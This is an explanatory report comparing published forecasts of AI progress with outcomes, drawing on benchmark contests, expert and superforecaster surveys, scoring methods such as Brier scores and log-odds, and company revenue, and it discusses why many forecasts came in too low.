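# Why AI capabilities may advance faster than academic forecasts, and why experts disagree about it

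## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are published predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect work and the economy. AI researchers, economists and skilled forecasters make them, and governments, investors and AI companies use them in planning. Enough short-range forecasts have now reached their target dates to be compared with what happened.

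AI scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare AI systems) rose faster than forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament, for instance, superforecasters, who are chosen for their unusually accurate past predictions, gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Yet the people who predicted little near-term change in growth and employment have so far been about right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reported early in 2026 that studies of single tasks gave mixed results and that no gains had yet appeared in aggregate economic statistics.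 Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the authors checked it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who draws the same contrast. He says AI systems are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. As a counterexample, Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies earned more revenue in 2025 than even enthusiasts had forecast. Still, differences in what the two groups were forecasting explain much of the contrast.

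### What "progress" can mean

Progress in AI can mean higher benchmark scores, a greater ability to do real work, more use in firms, or a measurable effect on output and jobs. In real work, nobody has written the task out neatly or supplied an automatic marker. Use in firms starts with adoption, when a firm begins to use the technology, followed by diffusion, its spread through the economy, including how intensively people use it. Any of these four measures can increase without an increase in the next.

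RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, shows the first gap. Its designers meant it to track how far AI can automate AI research, and they set a human expert's result at 1 on its scale. But Epoch AI points out that the problems are clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. An AI system can therefore beat the human score and still be unable to do the research. Benchmark tasks are also not a random sample of the work in a field. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, acknowledges in a note by one of its lead authors that people who build benchmarks mostly write tasks that AI cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. Those are the tasks AI is most likely to master next, so the choice of tasks explains some of the speed at which scores rise.

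Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products and workflows, and both from a measurable effect on society. They observe that computer scientists typically forecast the existence of a capability, while economists forecast its effect on the economy. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

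Even within one survey, the choice of target can move the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap: full automation requires deployment as well as capability, and survey answers shift with the wording of a question. Nobody knows how much of the 69-year difference is due to each.

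### Where forecasts come from

An expert survey relies on the judgement of people who work in the field. They know the technical problems first-hand, but few have a track record as forecasters, and those who respond may be unusually optimistic about their subject.

Skilled forecasters on a panel may know little about AI at the start, but they routinely look up how often similar things have happened and revise their numbers as news comes in. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to work on 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Public platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone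 who wants to enter one. Their questions must be ones a referee can settle, so they have to replace "human-level AI" with a narrower target. That target is usually easier to reach, so dates from these platforms tend to be earlier than dates from surveys.

Trend extrapolation needs only a series of measurements, such as benchmark scores or the amount of computation that companies use for training, and the assumption that the trend will continue. Some forecasters project the computation forward until it matches an anchor such as the computing capacity of the human brain, which is awkward because estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Extrapolation has the advantage that anyone can repeat it, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

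In economic models, most of the forecast about AI is in the inputs. An economist assumes which tasks AI can do, how much it saves on each, how readily cheap tasks can substitute for expensive ones, and how fast firms invest. The model then calculates growth, wages or employment from those assumptions. (GATE, a model from Epoch AI, combines a forecast of capability with a model of automation across the economy.) An economist who underestimates AI's capability may still predict growth correctly if she also overestimates how fast firms will adopt it. A correct growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that the economist understood the technology.

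These sources also influence one another. Survey respondents look at trend charts and superforecasters read surveys, so four forecasts that agree are not four independent confirmations.

### Scoring

Many questions ask for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark on 31 December. The usual check compares the outcome with the median forecast, the middle value of the group's answers. This comparison is simple, but it leaves out how uncertain each forecaster was. Suppose two forecasters both answer 50%, one with a plausible range of 20% to 80% and the other with a range of 45% to 55%. If the score is 70%, the first forecaster's range included it, but the second forecaster was badly wrong. The apparent size of a change also depends on the units used. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it halves the number of failures.

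A more informative check uses the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score, a common rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 10%. Statisticians call any rule with this property "proper".

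A single outcome can't show whether a 10% forecast was right, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Forecasters therefore care about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About one in ten of the events to which a person gives a 10% chance should happen. Checking this takes many questions, and questions about AI are slow to resolve. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and some of those were about bioweapons and renewable energy.

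Judging forecasters on too few questions can also mislead, because a single surprise proves little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will pass a certain mark on a benchmark by December, a rival gives 40%, and AI passes it. The result was four times as likely on the rival's view, so a reader who had no preference should now favour the rival by four to one. But a reader who had favoured the first forecaster by nine to one, because of her good record, should still favour her by nine to four.

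Now suppose there are ten benchmarks, the two forecasters give the same 10% and 40% on each, and AI passes the mark on all ten. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply to four to the tenth power, so the results favour the rival by about a million to one. That is enough to outweigh any good record held by the forecaster who said 10%. But suppose all ten results depend on one new training method, which lifts every score past the mark if someone finds it and leaves every score short if nobody does. Then the forecasters disagreed only about whether someone would find the method, and all ten results together favour the rival by four to one, the same as one result would.

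Results on different benchmarks are only partly independent. Researchers run the same few AI systems on all the benchmarks, and Epoch AI found that scores on five benchmarks it reviewed were quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. Several forecasts from the same two or three years that proved too low should therefore count for more than one miss, but for much less than the same number of independent misses.

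A forecaster should also do better than a rule that takes no skill. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants with two such rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so short-range scores may be of little help in identifying trustworthy long-range forecasters. Nobody can check calibration on human-level AI itself, because it is a one-time event that has not happened.

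### The time horizon and the Capabilities Index

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast that runs for years needs a measure with no upper limit. Forecasters now rely on two such measures.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed to state the capability of an AI system in human working time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, as a skilled person would take to do it, that the system completes half the time. To measure it, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 current tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

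log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the system succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *α* rises with the system's ability, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*, in minutes. For example, with invented values of 6 for *α* and 1 for *β*, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, is about 24 minutes.

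METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, although people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work on its own. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Difficulty is based on how long the task would take someone with little context, such as a new hire. An employee who already knows the code would need less time. The error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so a measurement of four hours would not contradict a forecast of three.

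Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and this complicates drawing a straight line through the trend. METR's task set also has too few long tasks. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the present set, and its chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian, ends in May 2026. No one can score forecasts of much longer horizons until there are new tasks.

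The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks and uses no human times at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the capability of the AI system and *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope *α* is larger when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a system one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, one four units above scores 98%, and one five units above scores 99%. One more unit of capability therefore adds 23 points in the middle of the range but only about one point near the top. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no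 longer separates the best systems.

To get round saturation, the index uses AI systems that researchers have tested on both an old benchmark and a new one. Each system's two scores help to place the benchmarks on a common scale, so that a system tested only on the new one can be compared with a system tested only on the old. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point difference should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what an AI system can do. A specialised system may score low, and a developer can raise a system's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks.

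Nguyen and Fithian describe a tradeoff between human time, which is a unit anyone can understand, and the index, which covers many more benchmarks but uses a unit that has no meaning outside it. Both measure performance under test conditions, not how many firms use AI or how many jobs have changed.

### Three claims

People who say that experts underestimate AI may mean only that benchmark forecasts were too low. This is the most modest version of the claim and the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

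A bolder claim is that the dates experts give for human-level AI are too late. The median survey date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. This suggests that researchers had come to think their earlier dates were too late, but it does not show that 2047 is too late. Anyone who argues that from benchmark results must assume that rising scores track progress towards doing every task, which seems to include physical ones. People who study the same scores disagree about this assumption. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and argues that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

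The boldest claim is that economic models predict too little growth and too little change in employment. For this to be true, AI must do real work, firms must use it widely, and no bottleneck task (one that limits total output however cheap the others become) can hold back the gains. Human-level AI isn't required, since less capable AI could still produce more growth than a cautious model predicts. But benchmark results are only indirect evidence about this claim. An economist can accept all of them and still expect modest growth if she thinks the tasks AI does badly are the ones that limit output.

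## How forecasts of AI capability compared with what happened

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine learning group at Berkeley, commissioned one of the earliest public contests in forecasting AI. It ran on Hypermind, a site where people earn money for accurate predictions. Entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Later contests also used two of these benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams that range from secondary-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the system.

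When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Entrants expected 12.7% by June 2022, but AI reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and AI reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range that entrants had given a 90% chance. Scores were slightly above the forecast on video recognition and slightly below it on altered images.

Timing made the miss on MATH look larger. Google published the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the record on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But the entrants had also predicted 52% for June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early.

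In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. By that June, AI had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that he had slightly overestimated the MATH result and underestimated the MMLU result, with both well inside his range. The crowd on Metaculus did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time looked too low because combining two already published methods should give about 74%.

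He concedes that two results are a small sample, but they changed his mind about experts. After the first year, he had thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did, but he based that impression on hallway conversations. He now suspects that researchers forecast better when they have to write down a number and have a small reward for getting it right. Researchers who volunteer a forecast may also know more than those who don't.

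### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. Minerva appeared during the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

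For the AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved. Superforecasters had given 9.3% to the result on MATH, and AI experts had given 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Both groups had given lower probabilities to AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with superforecasters at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%.

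On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. If a single improvement in language models produced all four results, the evidence favours the experts by little more than four to one.

Another reason for caution is that the experts' better results on AI may owe something to a general optimism about technology as well as to knowledge of the subject. In the tournament, they expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it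 cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the institute found no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the current trend.

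Steinhardt also noted that in the first round of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva took the record to 50.3% that same summer. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Superforecasters gave the eventual result a 9.3% chance, which suggests that the group did not raise its forecasts enough.

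Later forecasts of the olympiad result were much closer. The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has a harder target, since the winning system must be open-source. In early 2025, its median forecast was April 2026. Shortly before the event, traders on the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at 45%. These forecasters had an advantage, because Google DeepMind had announced in 2024 that its AI had reached silver-medal standard. The tournament's participants forecast three years ahead without that information.

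The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The expert panel's short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel began in June 2025, so most of its questions are still open, but some of its forecasts about benchmarks have already proved wrong.

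FrontierMath is a set of original problems, many of which would take a doctoral student in mathematics days to solve. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed the median expert's forecast more than three years before 2030. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and says that this was higher than most members' forecasts. The experts' forecasts varied widely, and Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

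The comparison is less straightforward for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately afterward, on problems from the third quarter of 2025. Because the experts were forecasting the best score, the final result cannot be lower than 33%, even if AI systems do worse on later problems.

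Todd gives a different figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's organisers keep adding problems, so a score means little unless the problem set is known. A reader commented on the institute's post that the 33% came from a set of only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight correct answers out of 15 would make 53%, so Todd's figure may refer to another AI system on the same set, or to another set of the same size. This explanation rests only on arithmetic, and the 33% is safer to use because its problem set is known.

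Each of the 15 problems is worth almost seven points, so the 14% forecast amounts to about two correct answers, and chance alone could easily move a score by one or two answers. The same reader pointed out that the best four earlier systems had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 thus raised the number of problems that some AI system could solve from three to five. The forecast was too low on either figure, but the jump from 7% to 33% makes the improvement look larger than it was.

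The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are for the end of 2026, so they can't be scored yet. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months to go. METR's error bars are wide, so the result does not yet show that the experts' forecast was too low. Todd's forecast for December is 6 hours.

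Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The institute also asked panel members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of historical importance, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

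### A major open problem in mathematics

The widest gap between a forecast and a reported result is in mathematical research. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a group that regularly surveys AI researchers, questioned more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians have solved only one of them.

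In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. Todd, writing on 24 October 2026, expects that validation could take several years. He also says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, though this too is based largely on OpenAI's own announcement.

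If the proof holds, the median forecast was almost 28 years too late. Individual forecasts could still have been reasonable, because someone whose median date was 2054 may have allowed a small chance of success within two years. If the proof fails, the forecast remains untested and could even turn out to be too early. The hundreds of smaller results would then be the better evidence that researchers had underestimated AI in mathematics, provided that independent mathematicians confirm them.

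In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts an easier version of the question, which counts a problem as solved if AI "substantially" assists a human mathematician. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off".

AI Impacts' respondents expected faster progress on some tasks than on others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's previous survey, from 2023. Its respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model. They expected original mathematics to take decades.

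### The AI Digest survey

People who already expected fast progress have a better record on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people in AI who were worried about where it was heading. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

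The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench (1.1, against a result of 1.13) and FrontierMath (40%, against 40.7%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from Python projects (88%, against 80.9%), and too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions (62%, against 82%). On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and described the forecast as fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

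Two things make the good results a little less impressive. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 ranked participants answered after the announcement. Two-thirds of participants could therefore start from scores that already included a large part of the year's gains. The RE-Bench result is also incomplete. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other leading systems might have scored higher if tested.

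Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results cannot show which group is right about human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped to run the survey, remarks that because the forecasts were about right, a naive reading would put AI on course for human-level performance in 2030.

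The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasters by. The largest error was the 30% forecast. According to Epoch AI, participants underestimated how much a language model could help someone without expertise to create a biological threat.

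Their largest overestimate was of public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier.

### Revenue and the *AI 2027* scenario

Revenue grew faster than even these enthusiasts predicted. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers giving participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold.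 Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December, however, may turn out too high.

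*AI 2027*, a scenario that Eli Lifland co-wrote, describes AI systems that take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 18 months after its start would take between 20 and 26 months. The project is assessing its own scenario, and the comparison so far covers only the period before the sharp acceleration that makes the scenario controversial. Todd adds that the scenario shows the authors' single most likely course of events, in which things happen earlier than in their median forecast.

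Overall, events moved somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, which many people considered extreme, but revenue was much higher. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual annualised revenue was then around $65 billion.

### The forecasts and outcomes together

In the table, "higher" means that the outcome exceeded the forecast, or that AI achieved something to which forecasters had given a low probability.

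| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Higher |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Higher |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly higher |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slightly lower |
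| 2022 tournament | Result on MATH | 9.3% chance (superforecasters), 21.4% (experts) | Happened | Higher |
| 2022 tournament | Result on MMLU | 7.2% chance, 25% | Happened | Higher |
| 2022 tournament | Result on QuALITY | 20.1% chance, 43.5% | Happened | Higher |
| 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance, 8.6% | Happened | Higher |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About equal |
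| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About equal |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Lower |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Higher |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Higher |
| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Higher |
| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Lower |
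| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not validated | Open |
| Expert panel, 2025 | FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Higher |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Higher |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Open |
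| *AI 2027* | Overall pace of events | Scenario's own pace | 70% to 90% of it | Lower |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Higher |

### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd concludes from 18 months of results that almost everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In his account, superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests as a rule of thumb that what these leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

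Most of the benchmark results in the table support his view. But people who already thought AI was moving fast wrote many of the forecasting questions. Epoch AI says the AI Digest survey was meant to track something like the world view of *AI 2027*, and about half of it concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Steinhardt's own group created the MATH benchmark. Such people choose benchmarks on which they expect progress, and few forecasting contests include a skill at which AI has not improved for years.

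New benchmarks also make large overestimates almost impossible, because a record score cannot fall. When the Hypermind contest opened, the record on MATH was 6.9% and the forecast for the next year was 12.7%, so the forecast could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Any very large error on such a benchmark will be an underestimate, however good the forecasters are. SWE-bench Verified had the highest starting score of the AI Digest benchmarks scored as percentages, which left more room to overestimate, and it is the one that participants overestimated.

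This lopsidedness explains why the most striking errors all point the same way. It does not explain why outcomes beat the median forecast so often, since a well-placed median should be too high about as often as it is too low. How much weight that pattern deserves depends on how many separate surprises there have been. Nearly all the underestimates concern mathematics, programming or exam questions, and involve closely related AI systems. One could group them into three episodes: the improvement in language models in 2022 and 2023, the gains on mathematics and programming in 2025, and the further jump in 2026. If each episode had been equally likely to surprise forecasters in either direction, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of all three coming out above the forecasts. This is some evidence that forecasts tend to be too low, but much weaker evidence than a list of a dozen failed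 forecasts appears to be. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's basic weaknesses.

The size of the errors strengthens Todd's case. Two of the four results in the first Hypermind contest fell outside the 90% range, which should happen rarely. The median expert expected AI to take more than four years to reach a FrontierMath score that it passed in about one. Even by Todd's rule, the company leaders' timings were wrong by a factor of three at most. However, the leaders' boldest claims remain untested. Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come.

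Several forecasts did not underestimate progress. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were well calibrated on the 2023 results, and the AI Digest participants were about right on two of five benchmarks and too high on a third. Some traders also expected the rise in FrontierMath scores. In July 2025, on a small play-money market called *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, they put the chance of reaching that score by the end of 2026 at about 57%. In December 2025, the price on a still smaller market, *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, implied only about a 27% chance of reaching that score by the start of 2027. With so few traders, neither price is strong evidence of what informed people believed.

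Outside benchmarks, the forecasts' record is mixed. AI companies' revenue exceeded almost every forecast. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4% most panel members expected. But AI Digest's participants greatly overestimated public concern, and Todd agrees that the forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now have been right. His claim therefore holds best for mathematics, programming and AI companies' revenue, and so far it does not hold for the economy as a whole.

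## Why many forecasts came in low

Todd attributes his low forecasts of early 2025 to two mistakes. He misread the shape of the curve that benchmark scores follow, and he gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. He had corrected both by the end of that year, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. One person's account of his own mistakes is weak evidence about hundreds of other forecasters, but anyone can calculate how each mistake would affect a forecast and compare the result with published forecasts.

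### Reading an S-shaped curve as a straight line

Scores on a new benchmark usually rise slowly while AI systems fail nearly every task, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A forecaster who adds last year's gain in percentage points to this year's score will predict too low a score when progress speeds up and too high a score when it slows down.

Log-odds straighten the curve. The odds for a score *p* are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number:

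log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a reason to expect log-odds to rise steadily. It sets the log-odds of a score equal to *α*(*C* − *D*), so if capability *C* rises by a constant amount each year, the log-odds on any one benchmark do too.

On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% near the end of 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Another 38-point rise would bring it to 78% by the end of 2026. Over the same period, the odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) rose from 0.02 to 0.67, or about 33-fold. Another 33-fold rise would bring the odds to almost 22, which is a score of 96%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. For that month, constant growth in log-odds predicts about 90%, and a straight line predicts less than 70%.

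How well the log-odds method works here depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25%, around the end of 2024 but did not release it until the following April. If a forecaster counts announced models as well as released ones, the starting score is 25%, the odds only doubled during 2025, and doubling them again gives 57%.

| Best score at the end of 2024 | Straight-line forecast for the end of 2026 | Constant log-odds growth |
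|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 78% | 96% |
| 25% (o3) | 55% | 57% |

The two methods give almost the same forecast from the higher baseline, and both fall far short of 94%. Choosing the right curve therefore helps only a forecaster who also chose the lower baseline. Measured from the 25% baseline, progress on FrontierMath sped up sharply in 2026, and no smooth extension of the 2025 gain would have predicted it.

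Log-odds do not always grow steadily either. On MATH, the competition problems in Steinhardt's contests, the best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. Another year at that pace, in points or in log-odds, would have taken it above 90%, but the score in June 2023 was 69.6%.

Straight-line extrapolation also fails to explain one of the largest misses. The panel that Murphy and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave a median forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Reaching that from o3's 25% requires about ten points a year, but the record rose 15 points in 2025 alone. Extending that year's scores in a straight line would have given a forecast much closer to the result, so the panel's members seem to have expected progress to slow.

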